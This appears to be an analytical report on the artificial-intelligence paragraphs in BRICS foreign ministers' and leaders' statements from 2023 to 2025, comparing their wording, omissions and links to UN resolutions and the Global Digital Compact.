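# Artificial intelligence in the BRICS foreign ministers' statements, 2023–2025

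## What the ministers' statements are, and the first AI paragraph in Cape Town, 2023

BRICS is a forum of states named after the initials of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The members' foreign ministers meet twice a year and usually publish a long text afterwards on wars, trade, climate, terrorism, reform of the United Nations (UN) and other subjects on which their governments agree. Since 2022, some of these texts have included a paragraph on artificial intelligence (AI) and how states should govern it.

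The AI paragraphs in the ministers' statements are short and not binding on any government. They are worth reading closely because they are among the few places where China, India, Russia, Brazil and South Africa state a common position on AI. The ministers changed that position between 2023 and 2025, mostly by adding or dropping phrases.

### Members, meetings and drafts

When the ministers met in Cape Town in June 2023, BRICS had five members. Brazil, Russia, India and China were the original four, and South Africa joined in 2011, according to a question-and-answer page that BRICS later put on its Brazilian website. In the Johannesburg II Declaration, issued at its summit in August 2023, BRICS (2023) invited Argentina, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to become full members from 1 January 2024. Argentina did not take up its invitation. Indonesia joined in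 2025, and in the leaders' declaration that July, BRICS (2025) welcomed it as a member and ten other states as "partner countries", a lower status. The number of members is slightly uncertain, because the question-and-answer page gives it as ten but lists eleven, including Saudi Arabia.

The number of members matters for the wording of the statements because BRICS works by consensus. In the New Delhi Declaration, BRICS leaders committed to keeping "consensus-based working methods" at every level of the group (BRICS, 2021). Any one government can therefore hold up a sentence it dislikes, and from 2024 more governments could do so.

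BRICS has no founding treaty, no budget of its own and no permanent secretariat. The chair passes to a different member each year, and the "Sherpas", senior officials who prepare the meetings for their governments, handle routine work. The South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA, 2025) describes how the Sherpas prepare the leaders' texts by collecting contributions from their national ministries and steering the drafts towards the leaders. The ministers' texts seem to be produced in a similar way, since whole paragraphs pass from one to the next almost unchanged.

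The ministers have two regular meetings a year. The first is a separate ("standalone") meeting under that year's chair, normally in the chair's own country and some weeks or months before the summit. The second takes place in New York each September, during the opening weeks of the UN General Assembly (UNGA). The next year's chair hosts it, so the two texts of a single year come from meetings under different chairs. The New York meeting is the older of the two, and *International Relations on meeting of BRICS Ministers of Foreign Affairs* (2016), published by the South African government, dates the first one to September 2006. In 2022, China ran the standalone meeting by video in May, and South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation (2022), in *Standalone BRICS Ministers of Foreign Affairs International Relations Meeting*, announced that South Africa, as incoming chair,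 would host the one in New York. In 2023, South Africa hosted the ministers in Cape Town on 1 June, and Russia chaired the New York meeting on 20 September.

### Joint statements, chair's statements and leaders' declarations

A joint statement is a text that every member's foreign minister has agreed to, word by word. If the ministers cannot agree on every paragraph, the host country may issue a chair's statement on its own authority. A leaders' declaration comes from the presidents and prime ministers at the yearly summit and ranks above anything their ministers publish. The ministers and leaders followed this ranking when they referred to each other's texts. In Cape Town the ministers cited an earlier leaders' declaration as the basis for their AI paragraph, and in Johannesburg the leaders "welcomed" the Cape Town joint statement.

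A reader can easily mistake a chair's statement for a joint one. India issued the *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document* (2026) after the ministers met in New Delhi in May 2026. Its title shows that it is not a joint statement, but it opens almost exactly as the Cape Town joint statement does, with the ministers exchanging views on global and regional matters and reaffirming their commitment to the BRICS partnership, and "the Ministers" remain the grammatical subject.

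None of the three kinds of text is legally binding. A treaty binds states because they consent to it, usually by signing it and often by ratifying it. The BRICS statements have no signature pages, ratification procedure or date of entry into force, and the forum has no court or secretariat that could check compliance. The ministers' verbs fit this status, since they emphasise, support, call for and encourage. When BRICS governments want firm obligations, they write a separate agreement. The Beijing Declaration of June 2022 (BRICS, 2022) refers to two of these, the treaty behind the group's Contingent Reserve Arrangement (a mutual safety net for members short of foreign currency) and a new agreement on customs cooperation, but to none on AI.

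The weight of the statements is political. Once all members have accepted a sentence, drafters can reuse it in later statements without reopening the argument, and a government that wants it removed has to ask. The presence of a phrase is therefore decent evidence that every member could accept it. Its absence is weaker evidence, because the published text looks the same whether a government blocked the phrase or nobody proposed it.

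### The paragraph itself

The joint statement that BRICS (2023) issued in Cape Town on 1 June 2023 has thirty numbered paragraphs. One of them, paragraph 26, is about AI. It has two sentences and 83 words, and it sits between a paragraph on cybercrime and one on human rights.

The ministers began by emphasising the "responsible and ethical development and use" of AI for socio-economic development and "inclusive growth of all societies". They did not define "responsible" or "ethical", and a government could apply both words to almost any AI policy. The goals they chose are more informative, because economic development comes first and the paragraph contains nothing about accidents, misuse or weapons.

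In the second sentence, the ministers supported "communication and cooperation on AI technology" for mutual benefit, which obliges nobody to share anything in particular. They then called for "strengthening AI international governance". This is the most forceful phrase in the paragraph, but they did not say which existing governance they meant or which institution should strengthen it. They also encouraged "policy exchanges and dialogues on AI".

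The next part is the most ambitious and the most heavily qualified. The exchanges and dialogues were to take place "with a view to exploring to establish an effective global governance framework". The odd grammar reads as if one delegation had wanted to establish a framework and another had wanted to explore whether to have one, though that is a guess. Whatever the drafting history, the ministers only encouraged conversations that might look into a global framework for AI, which is well short of demanding one.

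The ministers did say that the purpose of such a framework would be to "protect human rights and spur innovation and economic growth", a phrase that had disappeared by the Rio de Janeiro text of April 2025. The next paragraph of the Cape Town statement may help explain why China and Russia agreed to put human rights first in that list. In it, the ministers agreed to treat all human rights, "including the right to development", on the same footing and with the same emphasis, and they rejected "double standards" in the promotion of rights. On this understanding, a framework that helps poorer countries grow already serves human rights, so the phrase commits a government to less than it would in a text that put civil and political rights first.

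### What the paragraph lacks

In their AI paragraph, the ministers called for stronger international governance and possibly a global framework, but they named no forum and did not mention the UN. They mentioned the UN almost everywhere else in the Cape Town statement. Near the start, they affirmed "the central role of the UN" in the international system. On terrorism they gave the UN a "central and coordinating role", and on climate they described its climate convention as the "appropriate and legitimate international forum". In paragraph 25, directly before the AI paragraph, they welcomed the work of a UN committee that was drafting a cybercrime convention under a General Assembly resolution.

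One explanation is that there was less UN work on AI to name. The cybercrime committee had a mandate from the General Assembly and a draft to finish, while in June 2023 the Assembly had nothing comparable under way on AI governance. This can be only part of the explanation, because the ministers could have cited the recommendation on the ethics of AI that UNESCO, a UN agency, adopted in November 2021. They could also have applied their general formula about the UN's central role to AI without naming a particular process. The published text does not show whether a member objected or the idea had not come up.

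The AI paragraph also omits two other terms that matter later. "Capacity building", for AI, means helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to develop and use the technology. "Global South" is the collective name for developing countries. Less can be inferred from these omissions, because neither term appears anywhere in the Cape Town statement. The ministers wrote "developing countries" throughout. The AI paragraph comes closest to either idea when it refers to the growth of "all societies", but it expresses this as a hope and doesn't say how to achieve it.

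### Paragraph 57 of the Beijing Declaration

The ministers opened their AI paragraph with "In line with paragraph 57 of the Beijing Declaration". The leaders had adopted that declaration at the video summit China hosted on 23 June 2022. Paragraph 57 is much longer than the ministers' paragraph, at about 200 words and seven sentences. The table compares the wording.

| Subject | Beijing Declaration, paragraph 57 (leaders, June 2022) | Cape Town joint statement, paragraph 26 (ministers, June 2023) |
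|---|---|---|
| Conduct | "Ethical and responsible use" | "responsible and ethical development and use" |
| Cooperation | "information exchanges and technical cooperation on AI technology" | "communication and cooperation on AI technology" |
| Risks | Privacy, manipulation, bias, human-robot interaction, employment, "singularity" | None |
| Safeguards | Trust, security, transparency and accountability, to promote "trustworthy AI" | Human rights, as an aim of a possible framework |
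| Beneficiaries | Society and humanity, with emphasis on "marginalized and vulnerable groups" | "all societies" |
| Governance | "a common governance approach which would guide BRICS members" | "an effective global governance framework" |

The ministers kept the ethical vocabulary, the support for technical cooperation and the link to economic growth. Like the leaders, they were tentative about governance. The leaders had encouraged comparative study "toward developing" a common approach, and the ministers encouraged dialogue with a view to exploring a framework.

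The ministers cut the whole list of risks. In Beijing, the BRICS leaders had expressed concern about an odd mix of things, including privacy, bias and the "singularity", which they did not define. The word usually refers to a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself beyond human control or understanding. Several of the leaders' concerns were specific enough for a government to organise work around them. The Cape Town paragraph only implies that AI might do harm, through the words "responsible", "ethical" and "protect".

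The larger change is in who the rules would cover. In paragraph 57, the leaders wanted an approach to guide BRICS members. A year later the ministers wrote about international governance and a global framework, neither of which appears in that paragraph. The two aims are compatible, since a group can settle its own practice and then promote it abroad. But with the phrase "in line with", the ministers cited a higher-ranking text in support of a position that went well beyond it. Like paragraph 57, their AI paragraph does not mention the UN.

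Most of paragraph 57 was itself taken from an earlier foreign ministers' statement, so Cape Town's AI paragraph was the first only within the 2023–2025 period. The foreign ministers' joint statement of 19 May 2022, published five weeks before the Beijing summit, has a nearly identical paragraph 18, which also mentions singularity (BRICS, 2022). The leaders added two sentences about digital technology and sustainable development at the start. Both versions refer to the BRICS communications ministers, whose declaration BRICS (2021) lists as dated 22 October 2021. Indian Bureaucracy's *MoS Devusinh Chauhan chairs 7th Meeting of BRICS Communications Ministers* (2021) records that those ministers had voiced concern about the "risks and ethical dilemma" of AI, so the list of worries goes back, at least in outline, to telecommunications officials.

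The foreign ministers took up AI later. Neither their media statement of June 2021, *Meeting of the BRICS Ministers of Foreign Affairs / International Relations* (2021), nor the joint statement on the multilateral system that BRICS (2021) issued with it mentions AI. The ministers' text from New York in September 2022, which the South African government published as *International Relations and Cooperation on meeting of BRICS Ministers of Foreign Affairs* (2022), has no AI paragraph. It covers cybercrime in paragraph 20 and human rights in paragraph 21. The Cape Town statement has a paragraph on AI between those two subjects.

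### Johannesburg and New York, 2023

The BRICS leaders met in Johannesburg less than three months after Cape Town. Their declaration of 23 August 2023 runs to 94 paragraphs and covers the digital economy, cybercrime, satellites, vocational training, tourism and traditional sports, but it does not mention AI. It is connected to AI only indirectly, through paragraph 11, in which the leaders welcomed the whole Cape Town joint statement, including its AI paragraph.

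The declaration's silence on AI is more curious because one of the leaders discussed it at the summit. In *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, Xi (2023) told the other leaders that BRICS countries had agreed to launch an AI study group "at an early date" within the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, a joint body for work on new technologies. Xi also wanted the members to "jointly fend off risks" and to develop governance frameworks and standards with broad consensus, so that AI would become more "secure, reliable, controllable and equitable". None of this reached the declaration, not even the study group that Xi said they had agreed to launch. Perhaps some members resisted, or perhaps the Sherpas had closed the text before anyone raised the matter. Either way, the most powerful member said it wanted more on AI than all five members put in their joint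 declaration.

Four weeks later, on 20 September 2023, the ministers met in New York with Russia in the chair, and the AI paragraph returned. It is paragraph 24 of 30 in the joint statement, which Brazil's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same day, and it repeats the Cape Town wording with two changes. The New York text corrects a verb tense ("encourage" became "encouraged"), though it keeps "exploring to establish", and it drops the reference to paragraph 57 of the Beijing Declaration. The most likely reason for dropping the reference is that the Johannesburg Declaration, which the ministers cited elsewhere in the statement, had replaced Beijing's as the latest leaders' declaration and had no AI paragraph to cite.

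The text around the AI paragraph had changed more than the paragraph itself. In New York the ministers used the term "global South" when they discussed the G20 group of large economies, and they asked for capacity building in the paragraphs on development aid, climate and biodiversity. In paragraph 23, immediately before the AI paragraph, they supported "the leading role of the United Nations" in dialogue on the security of information and communication technologies (ICTs), the heading the statements use for cybersecurity and cybercrime. The ministers did not yet apply any of this language to AI.

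## Nizhny Novgorod, June 2024: a statement with no AI paragraph

The foreign ministers next met on 10 June 2024 in Nizhny Novgorod, during Russia's year in the chair. It was their first regular meeting since the group's enlargement that January. Their joint statement (BRICS, 2024) has 54 paragraphs, none of which is about AI, compared with 30 paragraphs in each of the two 2023 statements. A search of the official PDF finds no instance of "artificial", or of "AI" as a word.

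The ministers covered the security of ICTs in paragraphs 47 and 48 and human rights in paragraph 49, without the AI paragraph that had come between these subjects in the Cape Town statement.

Paragraph 47, on ICT security, comes closest to addressing AI. The ministers underscored "the leading role of the United Nations" in dialogue on ICT security, including work on a "universal legal framework". They commended a UN working group on the subject and called it urgent to finish a convention that a UN committee was drafting against the criminal use of ICTs. This is much firmer than anything they had written about AI, because it names a forum, a legal goal and two bodies already at work. The ministers did not say that the paragraph covers AI, though one could argue that it does because AI systems are a kind of ICT.

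Paragraph 48 covers cooperation among the members. The ministers referred to a BRICS roadmap and a working group on ICT security, and welcomed a decision to set up a directory of contact points for the national bodies that respond to ICT incidents.

Two other passages cover activities that can involve AI. In paragraph 41 the ministers wanted stronger action against terrorists' use of "emerging and evolving technologies", a phrase broad enough to include AI, but their examples were the internet and social media. In paragraph 50 they expressed serious concern about the "exponential spread" of disinformation and misinformation. They did not mention AI-generated text, images or video, a common worry in discussions of the subject by mid-2024.

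### Two General Assembly resolutions

The ministers had little UN work on AI to cite in Cape Town. By June 2024 they could have cited a General Assembly resolution, and the Assembly adopted another on AI three weeks after they met. Such resolutions are recommendations that don't bind governments.

The United States led the earlier resolution, 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. The American representative told the Assembly that her government had engaged with over 120 countries on the text, according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

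Resolution 78/265 applies only to non-military AI. It encourages governments to develop their own rules, to have systems tested for risks before deployment, and to support tools such as watermarks that let people recognise AI-generated content. Its toughest request is that states "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. It also lists many ways to help developing countries, including finance, infrastructure and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", meaning that nobody has to hand over technology without consenting.

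The South Centre (2024), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, objected that the resolution did not stress open research and open-source software as ways to reduce the risks of AI. The objection seems fair because the text mentions open-source systems only in passing.

The ministers in Nizhny Novgorod could not have cited the China-led resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024, again without a vote, and the Assembly's record dates the draft 25 June, which was also after the ministers met.

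This resolution also leaves out military AI and deals mainly with help for developing countries. It encourages developed countries, and developing countries that are able, to offer training, technical assistance, joint laboratories and AI capacity-building centres. It asks the UN Secretary-General to report to the Assembly session that opened in September 2025 on the difficulties developing countries face, and to make recommendations. It includes human rights as a general principle, but not the American text's request to stop using particular systems. It is more favourable to open-source software, noting its "positive benefits" as well as its risks.

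The resolution also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The United States had by then restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the phrase fits China's objections to those controls. But the American resolution uses almost the same words, so Washington presumably had little difficulty accepting them.

ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* that when China presented the resolution, its ambassador, Fu Cong, said his government also wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. The resolution's wording is weaker. It recognises that the UN system has "an important role to play" in AI capacity building, and uses the phrase "central and coordinating role" only for development cooperation in general.

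### The Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, in New York on 22 September 2024. It is an annex to a longer text, the Pact for the Future. UN members negotiated it, so it has no single sponsor, unlike the resolutions. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later called its AI provisions the "first truly universal agreement" on the international governance of AI (UN Geneva, 2024). In those provisions, governments committed to setting up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, both within the UN.

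BRICS members split over the package. Just before its adoption, Russia, Iran and a few other states proposed an amendment about non-intervention in matters of national sovereignty and the primacy of talks between governments. According to the United Nations (2024), it would have played down the role of civil society and private companies. The Republic of the Congo moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation.

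The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact by consensus. Russia's representative, Sergey Vershinin, said his country was "distancing itself" from the consensus, but the objections that TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported were about disarmament and the role of non-governmental organisations in UN human rights work. China abstained on the Congolese motion and afterwards welcomed the Compact, as the Friedrich Naumann Foundation also noted.

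The table combines the UN's lists of sponsors, including states that joined resolution 78/265 late, with the result of the Congolese motion. It includes Saudi Arabia, whose BRICS membership was unclear.

| BRICS member in 2024 | Resolution 78/265 (US-led) | Resolution 78/311 (China-led) | Motion to set aside the amendment to the Pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Original sponsor | Later sponsor | In favour or not voting |
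| Russia | Not a listed sponsor | Later sponsor | Against |
| India | Later sponsor | Not a listed sponsor | In favour or not voting |
| China | Later sponsor | Original sponsor | Abstained |
| South Africa | Original sponsor | Later sponsor | In favour or not voting |
| Egypt | Later sponsor | Original sponsor | In favour or not voting |
| Ethiopia | Later sponsor | Later sponsor | In favour or not voting |
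| Iran | Not a listed sponsor | Original sponsor | Against |
| United Arab Emirates | Original sponsor | Later sponsor | In favour or not voting |
| Saudi Arabia | Later sponsor | Later sponsor | Abstained |

Sponsoring a resolution shows public support for it, but a state may accept a text without sponsoring it. Russia and Iran let the American resolution, 78/265, pass without asking for a vote, and India did the same with the Chinese one, 78/311. Still, the table suggests that BRICS could praise 78/311 more easily than 78/265 or the Pact. Every member except India had sponsored 78/311, while Russia and Iran had not sponsored 78/265 and had voted against the majority in the dispute over the Pact.

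The BRICS leaders' later statements fit this pattern. In October 2024 they welcomed resolution 78/311 and mentioned neither 78/265 nor the Compact. In July 2025 they mentioned the Compact but only took note of its adoption, wording diplomats use to acknowledge a text without endorsing it.

### New York and Innopolis, September 2024

The BRICS foreign ministers held their usual New York meeting, hosted by Brazil, on 26 September, four days after the Compact was adopted. They issued no joint statement. *Brics impasse at UN*, a *South China Morning Post* report by Patrick and Razdan, says that this had not happened before in the group's history and that the ministers had been due to publish a 52-paragraph text. Egypt and Ethiopia refused to sign because of a passage on Security Council reform, not because of AI.

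Brazil does not seem to have issued a chair's statement instead. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov's participation in a BRICS ministerial* (2024) lists peace and security, the world economy, sustainable development and the new category of partner countries among the meeting's subjects, but not AI. The abandoned draft may have contained an AI paragraph, but it is impossible to tell without the text.

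One day later, in the Russian town of Innopolis, the BRICS communications ministers adopted a declaration with thirteen paragraphs on AI. They defended the right of all countries to develop and use AI "on an equal basis" and urged the international community to help developing countries with AI capacity building (BRICS, 2024). They also repeated most of the concerns in the 2022 Beijing Declaration, including "singularity", and added generative AI to the list.

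They were more guarded about particular projects. They "note" a Russian proposal for an alliance of AI companies, a Chinese proposal for an AI cooperation centre, a Russian code of AI ethics and resolution 78/311. None of this wording obliges other members to take part.

The declaration also shows how slowly BRICS's own AI work was moving. Thirteen months after Xi announced the AI study group, the communications ministers were still noting discussion of draft terms of reference for it and three other groups, and encouraged all four to "start work immediately".

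### The AI wording of the Kazan Declaration

When the leaders met in Kazan, they welcomed the Nizhny Novgorod statement in the *Kazan Declaration* (2024), dated 23 October. Three of the declaration's 134 paragraphs covered AI, while the ministers' statement had no AI paragraph. The reverse was true in 2023, when the ministers had an AI paragraph and the leaders had none.

Paragraph 71 is mainly about data. The leaders said that fair data governance was critical for developing countries to benefit from new technologies, including AI, and called for a global framework to govern data.

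Paragraph 77 revises the sentence that the foreign ministers used in Cape Town and New York in 2023. The leaders again encouraged "policy exchanges and dialogues" on AI with a view to an "effective global governance framework", but they replaced the tentative "exploring to establish" with "establishing". They also replaced the aim of protecting human rights with the aims of boosting national economies and reducing risks, including malicious use, misinformation, leaks of private data, prejudice and discrimination. The framework was now to be "based on broad consensus", which is close to what Xi had asked for in Johannesburg. This condition gives a reluctant government some protection, since a framework it opposes is harder to describe as resting on broad consensus.

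In paragraph 78, the leaders supported the UN in playing "an important role in global AI governance", welcomed resolution 78/311 and looked forward to BRICS cooperation on AI capacity building in developing countries. The paragraph's opening words, about rapid technological change and "new opportunities for socioeconomic development", come almost unchanged from the resolution's preamble. The rest of that sentence in the resolution is a warning about improper or malicious uses of AI. The leaders left it out, although they had listed risks of their own one paragraph earlier.

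The phrase about the UN's role may also come from the resolution. The Assembly had recognised an important role for the UN system in AI capacity building, and the BRICS leaders extended this to AI governance as a whole. But "important" is weaker than their wording on ICT security in paragraph 54 of the same declaration, where they gave the UN "the leading role".

Xi told the summit about a China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center, according to Tracking People's Daily's *BRICS Summit Special*, a newsletter on Chinese official media. As in 2023, the declaration does not mention the project he raised.

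### Possible reasons for the omission

No known source explains why the ministers left AI out of the Nizhny Novgorod statement, but the other 2024 texts make some explanations less likely than others.

The foreign ministers wrote about AI in 2022 and 2023, although the communications ministers had been discussing it since at least 2021. In Nizhny Novgorod the foreign ministers also included paragraphs on transport and health, which have their own officials too. So they may not have omitted AI just because they left it to the communications ministers, who covered it at length.

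The Russian chair's priorities may have contributed to the absence of an AI paragraph. The statement is detailed on terrorism, sanctions and ICT security, and a host has some influence over what goes into a first draft. But it seems unlikely that Russia objected to the subject itself, since it had chaired the September 2023 meeting in New York, whose statement kept the AI paragraph, and it hosted the Innopolis and Kazan meetings.

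The group's enlargement is a more plausible reason. This was the first joint statement that the enlarged group's foreign ministers had to agree on, and the new members had not negotiated the 2023 wording, so the ministers could not treat an old paragraph as already agreed. The larger group could also deadlock, as it did in New York three months later. But the same members accepted three paragraphs on AI in October, so if one of them objected in June, it was probably to particular wording and not to having a paragraph on AI at all.

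The timing of UN resolutions may also have mattered. In June the only General Assembly resolution devoted to AI was the American one, which Russia and Iran had not sponsored. By October nearly every BRICS member had sponsored a Chinese one, and the leaders based a paragraph on it. This would explain why the ministers did not write a new AI paragraph that mentioned the UN, but not why they dropped the old one, which cited no resolution and which the five original members had accepted twice.

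## Rio de Janeiro, April 2025: the UN and capacity building enter the text

The foreign ministers returned to AI when they met in Rio de Janeiro on 28 and 29 April 2025, with Brazil in the chair. BRICS's *Chair's Statement of the Meeting of Ministers of Foreign Affairs/International Relations* (2025) has 62 numbered paragraphs. Two are about AI, a third is about the data economy and a fourth mentions "sovereign AI" in passing. The statement is the first of the ministers' published texts to call for AI governance through the UN and the first to mention AI capacity building.

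### One recorded objection

The Rio text is not a joint statement. According to a footnote to its title, "Egypt and Ethiopia objected to parts of paragraph 8 of this document". Paragraph 8 is about UN Security Council reform, the issue over which the same two governments had refused to sign in New York seven months earlier.

The quarrel was over which countries to name. African governments hold a common position, the Ezulwini Consensus, that Africa should get two permanent seats on an enlarged Council and choose who fills them. In 2023, before Egypt and Ethiopia joined, the BRICS leaders supported a greater role in the Council for developing countries, "including Brazil, India and South Africa". In Kazan the enlarged group replaced the three names with "BRICS countries".

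According to ISS Africa's *New Africa BRICS members decry preferential treatment for South Africa*, Brazil wanted to restore the names of Brazil, India and South Africa, but Egypt and Ethiopia objected that this put South Africa ahead of other African states. Brazil then removed South Africa but kept itself and India, and Egypt and Ethiopia still refused. One official thought they mainly wanted to punish Brazil for its negotiating tactics. Chrispin Phiri, a South African spokesperson, said South Africa had stayed out of the argument. The leaders settled the matter in July in BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), where they went back to "BRICS countries" and China and Russia backed Brazil and India in a separate sentence.

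Brazil's foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, nevertheless claimed "a consensus among all the countries" in April, as quoted in TimesLIVE's *Growing Brics shows internal rifts as ministers fall short of joint statement* (2025). He was wrong about paragraph 8 but probably right about AI. Egypt and Ethiopia insisted on having their objection recorded. A government unhappy with the AI paragraphs could have asked for the same, but the footnote mentions no other objection. This evidence is imperfect because the text Brazil published was slightly rough. Paragraph 35, on cybercrime, still has a phrase in square brackets, which drafters normally use for unsettled wording. The leaders' adoption of much of the AI wording unchanged in July is better evidence.

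### Paragraph 56, clause by clause

The main AI paragraph has four sentences and about 160 words, nearly twice as many as its Cape Town predecessor.

The ministers began by calling AI "instrumental" for socio-economic development and inclusive growth. "For this purpose", they said, people should design, develop and use it in a "responsible, safe, secure, and ethical manner". The words "safe" and "secure" were new to the ministers' AI paragraph, though both were already in the title of the American-led resolution 78/265. By writing "for this purpose", the ministers presented safety as something that development requires, and they did not mention the people an unsafe system might hurt.

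In the second sentence, the ministers agreed that global governance of AI "must mitigate potential risks" and address every country's needs, "especially those of the Global South". They had not mentioned risks in the Cape Town paragraph, and here they included none of the examples that the leaders had listed in Kazan.

The third sentence, the longest, starts with the rights of governments. Global governance "must operate under national regulatory frameworks and the UN Charter" and "respect sovereignty". The Charter also protects governments, because it bases the UN on the sovereign equality of its members and generally bars the organisation from intervening in their domestic affairs. The ministers therefore protected national authority three times before they mentioned any other principle. Their 2023 AI paragraph had no such protection, perhaps because it proposed nothing that governments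 would need protection from.

A long list of desirable qualities follows, including "accessible", "dynamic" and "responsive". Most of these words exclude very little, because no government argues for the opposite. Personal data protection is more definite, because many members already have laws on it. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes such laws in Brazil, Russia, India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but finds no comprehensive one in Iran. The ministers also wanted governance to help overcome digital and data divides "within and between countries". The word "within" makes this a demand on their own governments as well as on rich countries.

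### The last sentence and its Cape Town counterpart

In the last sentence of paragraph 56, the ministers reworked the second half of the 2023 paragraph.

| Element | Cape Town, June 2023 | Rio de Janeiro, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | "strengthening AI international governance" | "strengthening AI international governance" |
| Institution | None | "through the United Nations system" |
| Framework | "exploring to establish an effective global governance framework" | The UN system, "as a fully inclusive and representative international framework" |
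| Dialogue | "policy exchanges and dialogues on AI" | "policy exchanges and dialogues on AI" |
| Aims | "protect human rights and spur innovation and economic growth" | "spur innovation and promote economic growth" |

In Rio the ministers treated the UN system as the existing framework, whereas in Cape Town they had treated a framework as something dialogue might eventually produce. They also went further than the leaders had in Kazan, who gave the UN only "an important role". If BRICS governments mean what they agreed to, they cannot accept a global framework run by the G7, which launched its own AI process in Hiroshima in 2023, or by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. SAIIA's *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* says the group generally aims to anchor AI governance in the UN "rather than OECD-led bodies".

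But the "United Nations system" includes the General Assembly, where every state has one vote, and specialised agencies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. The ministers did not choose among them. They also did not mention the scientific panel or the global dialogue promised in the Global Digital Compact, both of which diplomats in New York were still negotiating.

Calling the UN system "fully inclusive and representative" is also awkward because, in paragraph 8, the ministers supported a reform of the UN that would make it "more democratic, representative, effective and efficient". They may have been thinking of the General Assembly in one place and the Security Council in the other, but paragraph 8 covers the whole organisation.

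The statement no longer includes "protect human rights". The nearest replacement is the ministers' call for governance grounded in "the rights and interests of humanity". Treaties list human rights, individuals hold them, and UN bodies review how governments respect them. There is no comparable list of the rights of humanity, and no person can bring a complaint on humanity's behalf. Adding "interests" makes the phrase even vaguer, since a government can present almost any policy as serving humanity's interests.

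This change probably had little practical effect. The Cape Town phrase described the purpose of a framework that the ministers had only encouraged others to explore, so no one lost an existing protection. In paragraph 36 of the Rio text, the ministers repeated their general commitment to human rights from Cape Town, without exempting AI, and added a call for respect for democracy. The Chinese-led resolution 78/311, which they cited in paragraph 57, also includes human rights as a general principle. The leaders had already dropped the phrase from their own AI wording in Kazan, so the ministers may simply have followed the higher-ranking text.

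Before the substitution, a diplomat or campaigner could quote a BRICS sentence that made human rights the first purpose of global AI rules. Using the Rio text, they would have to build that argument from a general paragraph on rights and a resolution mentioned by number.

### Capacity building, data and "sovereign AI"

In paragraph 57, the ministers welcomed the prospect of BRICS members working together on AI capacity building in developing countries. Both this wording and the mention of resolution 78/311 closely follow the Kazan Declaration. The ministers offered no money, timetable or institution. It is also unclear who would help whom, because most BRICS members are developing countries that need computing power themselves.

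The ministers added a sentence of their own on open-source development, which means publishing software so that others can inspect, use and change it. They called this and international scientific cooperation "key enablers" of capacity in AI research, data protection, "data sovereignty" and other areas, but did not define data sovereignty. In *Analysing the AI Sovereignty Debate through the Experience of BRICS Countries*, Belli (2025) uses the term for a country's capacity to understand who processes data and why, to do such processing itself, and to regulate it effectively.

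Open source can help with some of this. SAIIA notes that Malaysia built its national AI programme on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that the United States cannot switch off a model already downloaded. But in the same article, SAIIA warns that Chinese firms have begun to withhold their best systems, and that a country that downloads a model still depends on foreign chips to run it.

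The ministers were more tentative about the data economy. In paragraph 58 they commended the "growing consensus" on a BRICS Data Economy Governance Understanding, which aimed for a roadmap of future work "to explore commonalities". Their caution seems justified. Jiang finds that China, Russia, India and Brazil differ widely over which data must stay in the country and which bodies should regulate it, and BRICS has no common system for moving data between members.

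The term "sovereign AI" appears in paragraph 45, away from the paragraphs on AI. There the ministers expressed appreciation for technical discussions in the Partnership on the New Industrial Revolution, a BRICS programme for industrial cooperation. The topics included "sovereign AI for digital industrialization", solar power and medical equipment. The ministers didn't define the term, which people use in different ways. Belli defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand and develop AI systems while keeping control over them, and complains that Nvidia and Oracle use the idea to sell their products, as if buying them could make governments sovereign. In an industrial programme, the term probably means little more than domestic capacity to build and run AI for factories.

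### The Leaders' Statement of July 2025

According to ISS Africa, Brazil intended the ministers' text to become a draft for the leaders' summit. The BRICS leaders did use its AI wording in their separate Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence, issued on 6 July 2025, which was the group's first leaders' text devoted entirely to AI. They copied the third sentence of paragraph 56 in full, from "national regulatory frameworks" to the divides "within and between countries". They also kept the wording on the UN system, the policy dialogues and the link between open source and data sovereignty.

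In the statement, the leaders limited their guidelines to non-military AI and said global AI governance should have the UN "at its core". They wanted to avoid fragmented and duplicated governance efforts "at all costs", but recognised "complementary roles" for regional bodies and for arrangements that include companies and civil society. They promised to work towards launching the UN's planned dialogue and scientific panel. They also endorsed UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which the ministers had left out in Cape Town.

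Much of the rest concerns subjects that the ministers had left out:

- On intellectual property, the leaders wanted protection against unauthorised use of copyrighted work by AI, with fair payment.
- On technical standards, they warned against rules that keep small companies and developing economies out of the market.
- On bias, they asked for independent audits and named women, minorities and people with disabilities among those most affected.
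- On work and the environment, they wanted to protect workers' rights and to limit AI's use of energy and water.

They also included a paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with broadly human abilities. In 2022 the leaders had worried about an undefined "singularity". Now they worried that a few actors would control AGI and leave everyone else dependent on them. Their call for "ultimate authority and oversight from humans" was in another paragraph and concerned AI in general.

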